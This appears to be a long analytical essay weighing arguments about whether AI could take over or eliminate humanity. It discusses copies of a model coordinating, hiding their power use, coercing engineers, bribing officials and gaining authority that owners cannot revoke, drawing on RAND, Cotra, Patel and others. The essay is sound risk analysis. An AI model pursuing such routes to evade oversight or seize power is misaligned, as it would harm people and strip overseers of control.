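The argument first assumes that the copies share an aim and act on it together. Karnofsky stipulates this and uses it to answer the objection that rival AIs would keep one another in check. He argues that the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans are what matter, which is true only if the AIs are all on one side. Coordinating would be easy enough, since, as he notes, they could e-mail one another. But similar abilities do not create a shared aim. Prosecutors and defence lawyers have the same training and talk to each other constantly, yet they do not unite against everyone else. Copies of a single model are more alike than lawyers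 are, though the companies that run them give them competing jobs.

The second assumption is that people find out too late, or fail to act when they do. Karnofsky thinks a huge population of AIs could hide in a fairly small space, perhaps underground, but their electricity use would make this difficult. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and uses about a kilowatt including cooling, then 320 million copies at Karnofsky's running cost need 32 million chips and 32 gigawatts, roughly the output of thirty large nuclear reactors, which nobody could hide. Better algorithms would reduce the power needed. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues report, the same population would need about 130 megawatts after five years, which a single large data centre could supply.

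The blogger thought secrecy was unnecessary anyway, because people would argue about what to do, many companies would be profiting from the AI, and there would be no central machine to unplug. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports part of this. Once hospitals, banks or logistics firms rely on an AI, they may have the legal right to stop it but no workable way to manage without it. They can reduce the danger by keeping independent fallback systems and staff who know how to use them. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

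Finally, the copies' resources have to keep growing. Karnofsky expects each copy to earn as much as an unusually well-paid human, such as a scientist or a trader. But hundreds of millions of new traders would compete away one another's profits, and a flood of cheap programmers would lower the price of programming. Genewein and colleagues expect the cognitive work that today's AIs can do to become a commodity, with many interchangeable suppliers. In that case, most of the gain would go to customers and to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land, power stations and chip factories. The AIs could still become rich, but their wealth would grow more slowly than their number.

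### Power, chips and repairs

The main objection to this argument is that an AI that killed everybody would probably stop running too, because it depends on people to operate the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips. According to a post by AI Impacts, an AI chip lasts about five to seven years, after which somebody has to supply a new one. The chip supply chain is one of the most complicated in the world, with only a few firms at each stage, and much of the knowledge is held by engineers who learned it on the job.

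AI Impacts considers several replies. The AI might learn to do all this work, but until it had tested itself on the real machinery, it would be relying for its survival on skills it had never used. It could run the tests first, but an AI making semiconductors would be far easier to notice than a hidden motive. It might persuade or coerce the engineers, but it would have to win over particular people around the world instead of choosing the most gullible. Or it might not care about surviving, but then it probably has no long-term goals, and so has less reason to seek power.

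One critic complained that the post never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious ways to make it easier. In other online discussions, for instance, one participant proposed that AIs could build chips with electron beams, which is too slow for commercial factories but much simpler to set up. Another replied that unattended power stations would break down within weeks, long before the factory was ready. An AI could avoid this by stockpiling parts and building its own power supply beforehand, but that would again require heavy construction while people watch.

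The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, came to a similar view in its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate, asking only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to kill everyone, but could not rule out extinction by the other two routes. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist on the team, summarises the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

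In every case the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer explains that the last is necessary because some people would survive the initial attack, and the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgement that in a pandemic, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

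RAND's analysis is a strong argument against scenarios in which an AI kills everyone next year, but a much weaker one against Karnofsky's, because he also counts it as defeat if AIs enslave or forcibly contain humanity. An AI that wants power has a strong reason to keep electricians alive and working. Kings have always depended on farmers for food, but this has seldom stopped them from ruling. An AI's dependence on people gives them power over it only if enough of them can refuse to work at the same time and accept the consequences.

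### How many people would an AI need?

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its power supply, mine quartz, manufacture chips and construct buildings to house them. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten. She also thinks it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical tasks.

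In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree sharply about when AI could become self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, puts the chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years below 10 per cent, and his median estimate is fifty years. He argues that robots lack the touch and dexterity of human hands, and that a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a failed elbow motor cannot replace a worker whose body lasts for decades. He also suspects that if every semiconductor worker vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

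Cotra replies that robots are probably limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that companies will train AIs in the engineers' unwritten knowledge because it is profitable. She also allows that AIs might invent tiny self-replicating machines. But even the ordinary route in her forecast requires much better robots than anyone can make today, so an AI limited to existing technology could take neither route and would still need people.

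The number of people an AI would need is therefore important. Cotra asked Lee to imagine unskilled workers standing in for experts by wearing head cameras and following an AI's instructions through earpieces. She suggested that a few thousand of them, together with millions of robots, might be enough to sustain an AI civilisation. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because people would have to be on site wherever there was work to do, such as fixing jammed machinery at a mine in Chile or climbing a telephone pole. But he agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything.

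*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how people might arrive at such an arrangement without conflict. In its scenario, the law bars the most general AIs from operating openly outside special facilities, so the facilities run companies through human employees. This keeps people in work, but the AIs make the decisions, and the employees spend most of their time carrying out an AI's instructions. Many of them know that robots could do the job if it were legal.

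Two mathematical models suggest when an AI's dependence on humans would protect people. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), institutions that guarantee humans a share of what is produced last only while the AI's dependence on humans and its losses from conflict together exceed that share. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without human help and another 10 per cent in a conflict, and that people need a 25 per cent share. The arrangement is stable because 40 exceeds 25. If better robots cut the dependence to 10 per cent, the total falls to 20 and the AI no longer has a reason to keep the arrangement. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI populations rely on humans to restore them, which favours helpful AIs only if people direct their help towards the systems that treat them well.

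In both models, humans are a group that can bargain or choose. The workers with earpieces would also have to bargain or choose, and Lee doubts that they would put up with their position. Whether they did would depend on how far they trusted the AI and accepted its authority, and a large number of copies would not guarantee either.

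## The case that intelligence without authority and resources is weak

Sceptics about an AI takeover often accept that an AI could become very clever, but doubt that it could gain much power without official authority, money or people who will follow its orders.

Patel opens his essay of May 2026 with a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, its connection with power is weak, since physicists do not run the world.

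Two definitions of intelligence, skill at particular tasks and the ability to get one's way, are easy to confuse. AI companies can show that their systems are getting better at coding and mathematics, but anyone who concludes that the systems will soon be good at getting their way has to assume that these skills go together. Yudkowsky and Soares make that assumption when they treat steering events as a general skill. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but he doesn't think that training an AI to write code gives it much of either.

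### Where power comes from

In Patel's view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and the government gives the office its authority. A much cleverer person without the office could not order soldiers to move. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people about this, because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In Go, for example, players don't need anyone's cooperation to carry out their moves.

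Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, he also writes that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with that person's income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. He attributes the difference to the benefits of intelligence spilling over to other people, since smarter societies cooperate and save more. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. The national correlation is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores.

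Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. But a firm that beat all its rivals would have property, contracts and staff, and if AIs really ran it, they would have the resources that a lone scheming AI lacks. Patel disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how AIs could come to dominate, and much less about whether they could.

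In a related argument for AI Impacts in 2022, Grace wrote that how much a person can get out of modern society depends on whether other people employ, pay and listen to them, and on whether they are a citizen or a president. People may decide to give AIs very little of this support and status. If an AI's wages go to its owner, the AI could do excellent work for years without becoming more powerful, unless it can slip something into the work that furthers its own aims, such as a line in an advertisement.

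One reply is that winning trust is itself a cognitive skill. One of Patel's readers complained that he treats intelligence as mainly scientific or technical ability. Another asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and wrote that intelligence contributes a lot even though other traits matter too. Both points seem right. A politician who senses what an audience wants to hear is making a prediction from evidence, and an AI could learn to do the same. It could also hold a separate conversation with every voter, which no human candidate has time to do.

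The reply works better for trust than for authority. An actor who imitated the president perfectly would still not have the president's authority, and a persuasive AI still needs somebody with authority to give it some. So persuasion can give an AI access to power, but the AI depends on the people who granted that access, at least until it has resources of its own.

### Human leaders with AI engineers

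Patel says little about how people would compete with a hostile AI. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that people would have AI tools of their own to help them.

Barak and Edelman distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. Someone with a short-term goal makes a product that others can judge on its merits, such as software or a bridge design. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Someone with a long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until its results are known. Taking over the world is a long-term goal in this sense.

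They argue that AI could take control only if two hypotheses hold. The first is that there will be a powerful AI with long-term goals. The second is that, in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They accept the first for the sake of argument but doubt the second. If the second is false, people could get nearly all the benefit of AI from systems that have only short-term goals, and could use those systems to defend themselves. People might, for instance, use AI to produce software with a mathematical proof that certain attacks on it will fail.

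Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AIs. In the first firm, an AI can recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the chief executive can follow the reasoning and check the result. In the second, an AI pursues a strategy it cannot explain briefly, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that only an enormous tree of moves and replies would show. The owners would have to trust the AI blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would do so, and they think the world is too unpredictable for such elaborate strategies to work anyway. They conclude that an AI would be a much better engineer than a human but not a much better chief executive.

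AI Impacts argues that an AI acting by itself may have a large advantage over a person with AI tools in fast, minor tasks, but a small one in slow, important decisions. It compares this to mental arithmetic. Someone who can do sums mentally will use arithmetic more often than someone who has to get out a calculator, and may buy cheaper groceries as a result, but nobody makes a worse decision about a mortgage because it took a minute to find the calculator. AI Impacts adds that employers have a reason to prefer the person with the tools if the two perform about equally well, because an AI's values are hard to verify.

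The history of chess is less encouraging. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman recall that teams of a human and a program consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Programs then improved so much that the human became superfluous, though for a while the teams had looked like proof that people would always have something to add. A company executive differs from a chess player, however, in bringing legal authority as well as judgement.

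The argument also has an internal problem. By Barak and Edelman's own definition, nobody, including the human chief executive, can check a long-term strategy in advance. They point out that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it, and that undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics although it took thousands of years to discover. This helps with proofs and bridge designs, but a ten-year plan can't be tested beforehand. If an AI adviser's long-term advice were much better than the executive's own judgement, the executive could ignore it and fall behind, or follow it without fully understanding it and become a figurehead. The firm can stay both competitive and human-led only if AI isn't much better at strategy, which is what Barak and Edelman set out to show.

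A hostile AI might not need a long plan, either. It could rely on short-term skills throughout, breaking into computers and stealing money before deciding what to do next. One reader of the essay objected that Barak and Edelman have to rule out every kind of strategy, because an AI needs only one in which it greatly outclasses humans. They can reply that defenders would have equally skilled AIs for each short-term task. But that reply assumes that the defenders' AIs reliably work for them and that defending is not much harder than attacking.

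### Swedish leaders and their test scores

Barak and Edelman also use evidence about people to argue that processing information quickly is not the key to leading a company or a country. If it were, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in tests of that ability, about three standard deviations above average. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and about two-thirds of people score within one of the average.) They compare this with figures for Swedish men from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). Sweden's armed forces tested about 90 per cent of the men born between 1951 and 1980, nearly all at 18 or 19, long before any of them held important leadership positions.

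| Occupation | Average test score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
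| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Heads of large Swedish firms earned three times as much as doctors but had lower test scores. If scores follow a bell curve, about one Swedish man in five scored higher than the average head of a large firm. The heads were brighter than most men, but their firms plainly did not choose them for their test scores.

The same table gives some support to the other side, since chief executives of larger firms score higher on average. Dal Bó and colleagues found a similar pattern in politics, where ability increased at each step from unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Politicians also scored higher than their brothers, so family background does not explain the whole difference. Dal Bó and colleagues took the results as good news about the competence of elected leaders, which is nearly the opposite of how Barak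 and Edelman use them.

*Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, a larger study of Swedish executives by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), suggests that non-cognitive ability, which covers traits such as persistence and emotional stability, also matters. Chief executives differed from other highly skilled professionals most in this ability. On a combined measure of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height, the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 per cent of the population. In the 2014 working paper of the same name, such executives were in the top 0.2 per cent for pay, and these traits accounted for less than a quarter of their extra pay.

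These figures fit the view that intelligence is one modest advantage among many, but they are much weaker evidence that its returns diminish. In a simple model where test scores and earnings both follow bell curves and are measured in standard deviations from the average, the average score of people at a given level of earnings equals that level multiplied by the correlation between the two. The top 0.2 per cent of earners begins at about 2.9, so their average score of 0.85 implies a correlation of about 0.3. The square of the correlation, about 9 per cent, is the share of the variation in earnings that goes with test scores. A trait with that much influence could help equally at every level, and the people at the top would still not be geniuses, because most of them would have got there through other traits or luck. Adams and colleagues found that executives' pay rose with the traits in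 nearly a straight line, with no sign of levelling off.

### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, and several of their remarks about AI are now out of date. They said that reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to a reward, had seen very limited success outside games and other simple settings. By 2026 it was a standard way to train leading models to write software and solve mathematical problems.

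There was a mathematical reason to expect trouble. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a long series of steps, and each step may lead to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5 per cent risk at each step, it gets through 20 steps about 36 per cent of the time, but through 200 steps only about once in 29,000 attempts. The arithmetic is still correct, but a system that starts out competent enough to cut the risk to half a per cent gets through 200 steps about 37 per cent of the time. Developers now begin with language models that have already learned a great deal from text, so the obstacle is much smaller than it looked.

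Barak and Edelman also suggested that AIs might improve themselves mainly by acquiring more hardware, since better software would run into hard limits. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues report, however, better algorithms supply nearly half of the yearly growth in effective computing power. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulating people, because human intelligence does little to help someone get a bone from a dog. But a person is much better at getting the bone than another dog would be, and experiments since 2022 have found chatbots at least as persuasive as people on some questions.

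Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would excel at engineering has come true, faster than many people expected. Their claim about leadership could still be right. An AI that converts a 500,000-line program in under two weeks is doing a long job, but the goal is still short-term by their definition, because tests can show whether the new program works. The same applies to the famous mathematical problems that AI has solved, because others can check a proof. Nobody has yet let an AI run a large company for a decade, so the claim about chief executives is largely untested.

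The border between the two kinds of goal is also less clear than they suggest. One reader pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, before anyone knew whether his approach would work. Grigori Perelman completed the proof some twenty years later. Scientists often commit to strategies they can't yet test, and an AI that learned to choose good ones might have learned a skill that chief executives need.

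### Power from tools and accumulated culture

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Barak and Edelman. In their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology", they argue that people assessing AI's effects should measure power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. Human power has grown enormously through better tools, and AI is another tool, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

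In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. A cleverer program would not change this until people changed the institution. In slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products, and to further stages in which people adopt the products and adapt to them, so somebody has a chance to refuse at each stage.

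*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of obscuring a simple point. It borrows a joke from a paper that uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to prove that no machine could be larger than a human. It may be hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. Similarly, people may never agree whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

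The joke deals with the complaint that intelligence is too vague to compare, but not with the point about power, because a jumbo jet needs a runway and permission to land. Narayanan and Kapoor also made predictions that would count against their view if the predictions failed. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replies that there must be a ceiling somewhere, but that there is no reason to think it is at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the human level itself rises with better tools. They also admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, especially if AIs learn to improve themselves.

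In *Better without AI*, former AI researcher David Chapman disputes the kind of comparison with other apes that Bostrom draws. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. The technologies that made them powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture evolved and not because people were born smarter. The same is almost certainly true of the Industrial Revolution.

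AI Impacts illustrates the idea with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water. Bob, an average twenty-first-century American, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to many other people's intelligence, and to the banks and communications that let strangers cooperate. Even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann is therefore unlikely to outdo a whole society by itself.

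Chapman's history weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, but it doesn't explain why chimpanzees never built a culture like ours. Human brains are about three times as heavy as theirs, and humans evolved abilities for language and teaching. A chimpanzee raised in a human home still does not learn engineering. Greater intelligence may have been necessary for human power, even though it took a very long time to have much effect.

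An AI also would not have to start where Alice did, because developers train it on a large part of what people have written down. It begins with much of the culture that took humans thousands of years to build. AI Impacts thinks AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating with one another. But engineers learn some of what they know on the job, and other knowledge is built into machines. The owner of a factory can profit from thousands of engineering decisions without knowing about any of them, but an AI that had only read about the factory could not.

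### Comparisons within the human range

Nearly all the sceptics' evidence comes from comparing humans with one another. Patel compares physicists with presidents, and the Swedish averages range from 0.4 to 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Critics reply that people are so alike in intelligence that other differences determine who gets ahead. A study of professional basketball players might find that height hardly affects their pay, but that wouldn't show that someone of average height could do just as well. If a superintelligence were as far above people in intelligence as people are above tree shrews, we could learn very little about it by comparing Swedish doctors with executives.

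AI Impacts disputes the premise that people are nearly identical. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart. That range is wide even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random, which is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points by rough guesses. AI Impacts also notes that a person with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than an average person, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

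These figures show that large differences in ability can exist without large differences in power. But they only cover the range from poor players to the best humans, while the argument about superintelligence concerns ability above that range. AI Impacts considers this separately as a question of "headroom", or how much better than humans anyone could be at a task. Forks have little headroom because existing ones already do nearly everything a fork could do. Contests have more because each side benefits from being better than its opponent, however good both already are. Seeking power against opposition is a contest, so the sceptics' argument is especially vulnerable there to the reply that the figures cover too narrow a range.

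Another reply is that an AI can form a group by copying itself. If people are powerful because many of them cooperate, as Patel argues, then AI copies that share memories should become powerful more easily than people did. A reader of the EA Forum copy of Patel's essay imagined thousands of nearly identical AIs that combined a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. The reader wrote that Trump has authority but little idea of what physics and control over human labour would let him do with it. Every copy of the AI would have both kinds of knowledge, so the AIs would not need to get a scientist and a politician to work together.

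This is a good answer to the part of Patel's argument about talent. Copies could replace most of a software company's staff, and if they shared an aim, they would need only one another's trust. But they could not replace people outside the company in the same way. Copies cannot vote, and a court will not accept their agreement with one another as proof that they own a building.

### Authority that people can take back

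The two sides disagree about how readily people give AIs authority. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how quickly this happens, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that surveys of doctors count mundane tasks such as typing up dictated notes. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Neither study measures how much authority doctors give AI, because a doctor who consults a chatbot still signs the prescription and is legally responsible for it.

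Both sides expect companies to rely on AI for much larger decisions. According to the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan himself has described a future in which human chief executives leave most or all of the big decisions to AI systems. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud said that people in such an arrangement could end up like a "useless head of state", formally in charge of a machine economy they did not understand. They might live well for a long time, but they would be very vulnerable.

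A company that puts an AI in charge therefore does not show which side is right. A more informative test would be the owners trying to take their authority back for a serious reason, such as heavy losses or evidence that the AI was working against them. Until someone tries, the authority might still be easy to withdraw. If a board dismissed its AI chief executive and the business carried on much as before, the AI's power would have been only on loan, as Patel's account of authority suggests. But the board might find that no human could run the business any longer, or the staff, customers and lenders might take the AI's side. The AI would then have power that its owners could not revoke, gained the way Patel says people gain it, by getting others to rely on it and trust it.

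## What follows from strategies nobody can imagine

A board that wanted to take back authority from an AI chief executive would prepare for every kind of resistance its members could think of. Yudkowsky would answer that a more inventive mind could resist in ways they had not thought of. He can give the same answer to almost any obstacle a sceptic describes, so it matters a great deal how much this argument can prove.

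Sceptics sometimes argue that there is no way because they cannot think of one, which is sound only if they would probably have thought of a way if one existed. A strong chess player who sees no checkmate on the next move can be confident that there isn't one, but the 10th-century judge had no good reason to be confident that a box of pipes would never cool a house.

Believers sometimes make the opposite mistake of concluding that a strategy would succeed because they cannot rule it out. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, David Wolpert (2022) answers the worry that some inconceivable fact might overturn his own reasoning. He notes that quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance of a lion appearing out of thin air beside you on the sofa, and that physicists sit down anyway. He argues that the bare possibility of an inconceivable fact is no reason to disbelieve an argument.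 By the same logic, it is no reason to believe one.

An engineer who cannot rule out a disastrous failure is right not to certify a machine as safe, but a forecaster has to say how likely the failure is. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky suggests that people who build something capable of ending civilisation should replace the question of why it would be dangerous with "Why wouldn't it be?" He shifts the burden of proof only after arguing that AIs could win, which the shift itself could not have shown.

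### A failed search in numbers

A simple calculation shows what a failure of imagination is worth as evidence. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that a winning route exists, meaning some way for an AI with only human tools to prevail against opposition. Let d be the chance that people would have found such a route if it existed. They search and find nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that a route exists is now:

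p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

The first part is the chance that a route exists and the search misses it. The second is the chance that the search finds nothing, for any reason.

Suppose two people both start with a 50 per cent estimate that a route exists and differ only on how good people are at searching for one (all the figures here are invented). One thinks the search had a 60 per cent chance of finding a route if there was one, so when it finds nothing, her estimate falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 per cent. The other gives the search only a 10 per cent chance, so his estimate falls only to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47 per cent.

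| Chance of a route before the search (p) | After a failed search, d = 0.1 | After a failed search, d = 0.6 | After a failed search, d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 47% | 29% | 5% |
| 90% | 89% | 78% | 31% |

The argument from unimagined strategies is a reason to think d is small, and most of the disagreement over it is about d. With the air conditioner, d was close to zero, because the judge could have held the plans and thrown them away. If d is exactly zero, the failed search is not evidence either way, so p does not change.

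However, a failed search never raises the odds that the AI could win. The odds after the search are the odds before it multiplied by 1 − d, and 1 − d is at most one. Anyone who becomes more worried because nobody can describe how the AI would win has therefore made a mistake. If d is small, a failed search barely lowers a person's estimate, but the estimate has to come from somewhere else, such as the record of contests between unequal opponents. This is also why the argument doesn't persuade people like Patel. Someone who starts at 5 per cent because he thinks power depends on authority ends up at 5 per cent or less, whatever he believes about human imagination.

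Even if a route exists, the AI would still have to find it and then follow it successfully. If each step had an even chance of success, the 47 per cent would fall to about 12.

The belief that winning routes are plentiful is also in tension with the belief that people would have missed them all. If there are ten routes and searchers have an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each one, they will notice at least one 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With thirty routes, the figure is 96 per cent. Both beliefs can be true if the routes are hidden for a common reason, such as all depending on an undiscovered weakness in human psychology. But that is a much more specific claim than that many strategies are possible.

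### Has the search failed?

Many people who fear AI would say that the search succeeded long ago. Karnofsky thinks that AIs using fairly ordinary methods could defeat "the combined forces of the entire world", so he doesn't need to appeal to methods nobody can imagine. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online post for readers who think an AI without a body is harmless, lists dozens of things such an AI could do, from bribing officials to selling useful management software that firms would choose to install. Its case depends only on the AI having the skills of a human expert, superhuman speed and the ability to copy itself, though the post also takes for granted that a very intelligent AI would think of things people could not.

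The post's answer to a reader who rejects one of the entries is that the AI doesn't need them all. This is right when the entries are different ways to do the same thing. If an AI has five separate ways to raise money and each has a 30 per cent chance of working, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will work, and removing one only lowers that to 76 per cent. But the AI also has to do several different things, such as raising money, finding allies, staying hidden and overcoming resistance. If it has an 83 per cent chance at each of those four, it has less than a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at all of them. Having many ways to take the early steps does not make up for having no way to take the last one, and the post describes its final stages, in which the AI directs laboratories and builds robots, as more speculative.

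So the two sides often disagree about whether a route that has already been proposed would work. The calculation above leaves out this disagreement because it assumes that people recognize a winning route when they see one.

People may also have found more strategies than they have published. Grace and Muehlhauser told their researchers to hold back suggestions that were too hazardous, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is "deliberately non-operational", describing the conditions for a disaster but no procedures for causing one. A sceptic who finds no convincing plan in print may therefore be missing plans that careful people withheld.

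However, swindlers, spies and ambitious politicians have also spent centuries trying to gain power with money and messages, and they had far stronger motives than the few researchers, bloggers and forum readers who have looked for such strategies. Their failures raise d for any route that a person could have followed, but much less for one that needs ten thousand perfectly coordinated copies of an AI.

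### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics conclude that there must be something wrong with the argument that a superintelligence could escape a restriction because "a cleverer mind would think of something." The same reasoning would seem to show that it could escape any restriction, yet it could not beat a perfect player at tic-tac-toe or turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

Yudkowsky limits the argument to rich domains, which answers the objection as stated, because neither the paper game nor ordinary chemistry is one. But he also warns that "every game and every computer" is part of the extremely complicated real world. In his example, a tic-tac-toe program hires someone to punch its opponent. If every narrow domain is part of a rich one, the limit excludes very little and the objection still applies.

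Whether a strategy nobody has imagined could defeat a restriction depends on what the restriction rests on. Some restrictions rest on a list of blocked methods, so one unlisted method is enough to defeat them. Others rest on a law that covers all methods, including those nobody has thought of. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without looking at the design, because energy is conserved in every design. Similarly, chess allows a great variety of strategies, but no player can checkmate with a lone king.

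Many real restrictions depend partly on laws of mathematics or physics and partly on guesses about how people will behave. A random encryption key of 256 binary digits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so no AI will ever guess it, but the person who holds the key could still read it out to a caller who claims to be from the bank. When sceptics list the obstacles facing an AI, it helps to separate the two. For example, physical law means that an AI needs electricity, but the belief that nobody would be foolish enough to supply it is a guess about people.

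Even in a rich domain, the number of strategies does not show that any of them wins. There are infinitely many even numbers and none of them is odd. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* contains a small mathematical result that makes clear how little a larger choice guarantees. The paper applies it to extra resources, but it holds equally for extra strategies. Call the strategies people can think of Π₁, and let Π₂ be a larger set that contains all of them and more. If V is the value of a strategy to the AI, then:

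best V in Π₂ ≥ best V in Π₁

This holds as long as having the new strategies carries no penalty and doesn't make the old ones worse. The sign means "at least as great as", so the new strategies may include nothing better than the best old one. The result is also about the best strategy in the set, which an AI might not find.

### Unknown obstacles and inventive defenders

If there are routes to power that nobody has imagined, there are presumably unforeseen obstacles too. A supplier might go bankrupt, or an accomplice might confess to a relative. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing for some unforeseen reason, the plan works only about 35 per cent of the time, however good it looked beforehand.

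Believers can reply that unknown routes differ from unknown obstacles, because an AI can search for routes, while most obstacles aren't deliberate attempts to stop it. It can also drop a failing plan and try another. With three independent attempts, a 35 per cent chance of success rises to just over 72 per cent. This reply is good as long as the failures go unnoticed. A bankrupt supplier probably won't alert anybody, but the accomplice's sister might call the police, which would make the second attempt much harder than the first.

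Nobody has shown that the unforeseen routes to power and the unforeseen obstacles are equal, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, but they do make extreme confidence hard to defend. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying at the hands of AI. Taken literally, the remaining half a per cent has to cover every unforeseen obstacle, as well as the chance that such an AI never gets built or never wants to kill anyone. Kraus calls this premature, but adds that "uncertainty cuts both ways" and that it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory. A sceptic who put the risk at one in a million would have to be just as sure that there were no unforeseen routes.

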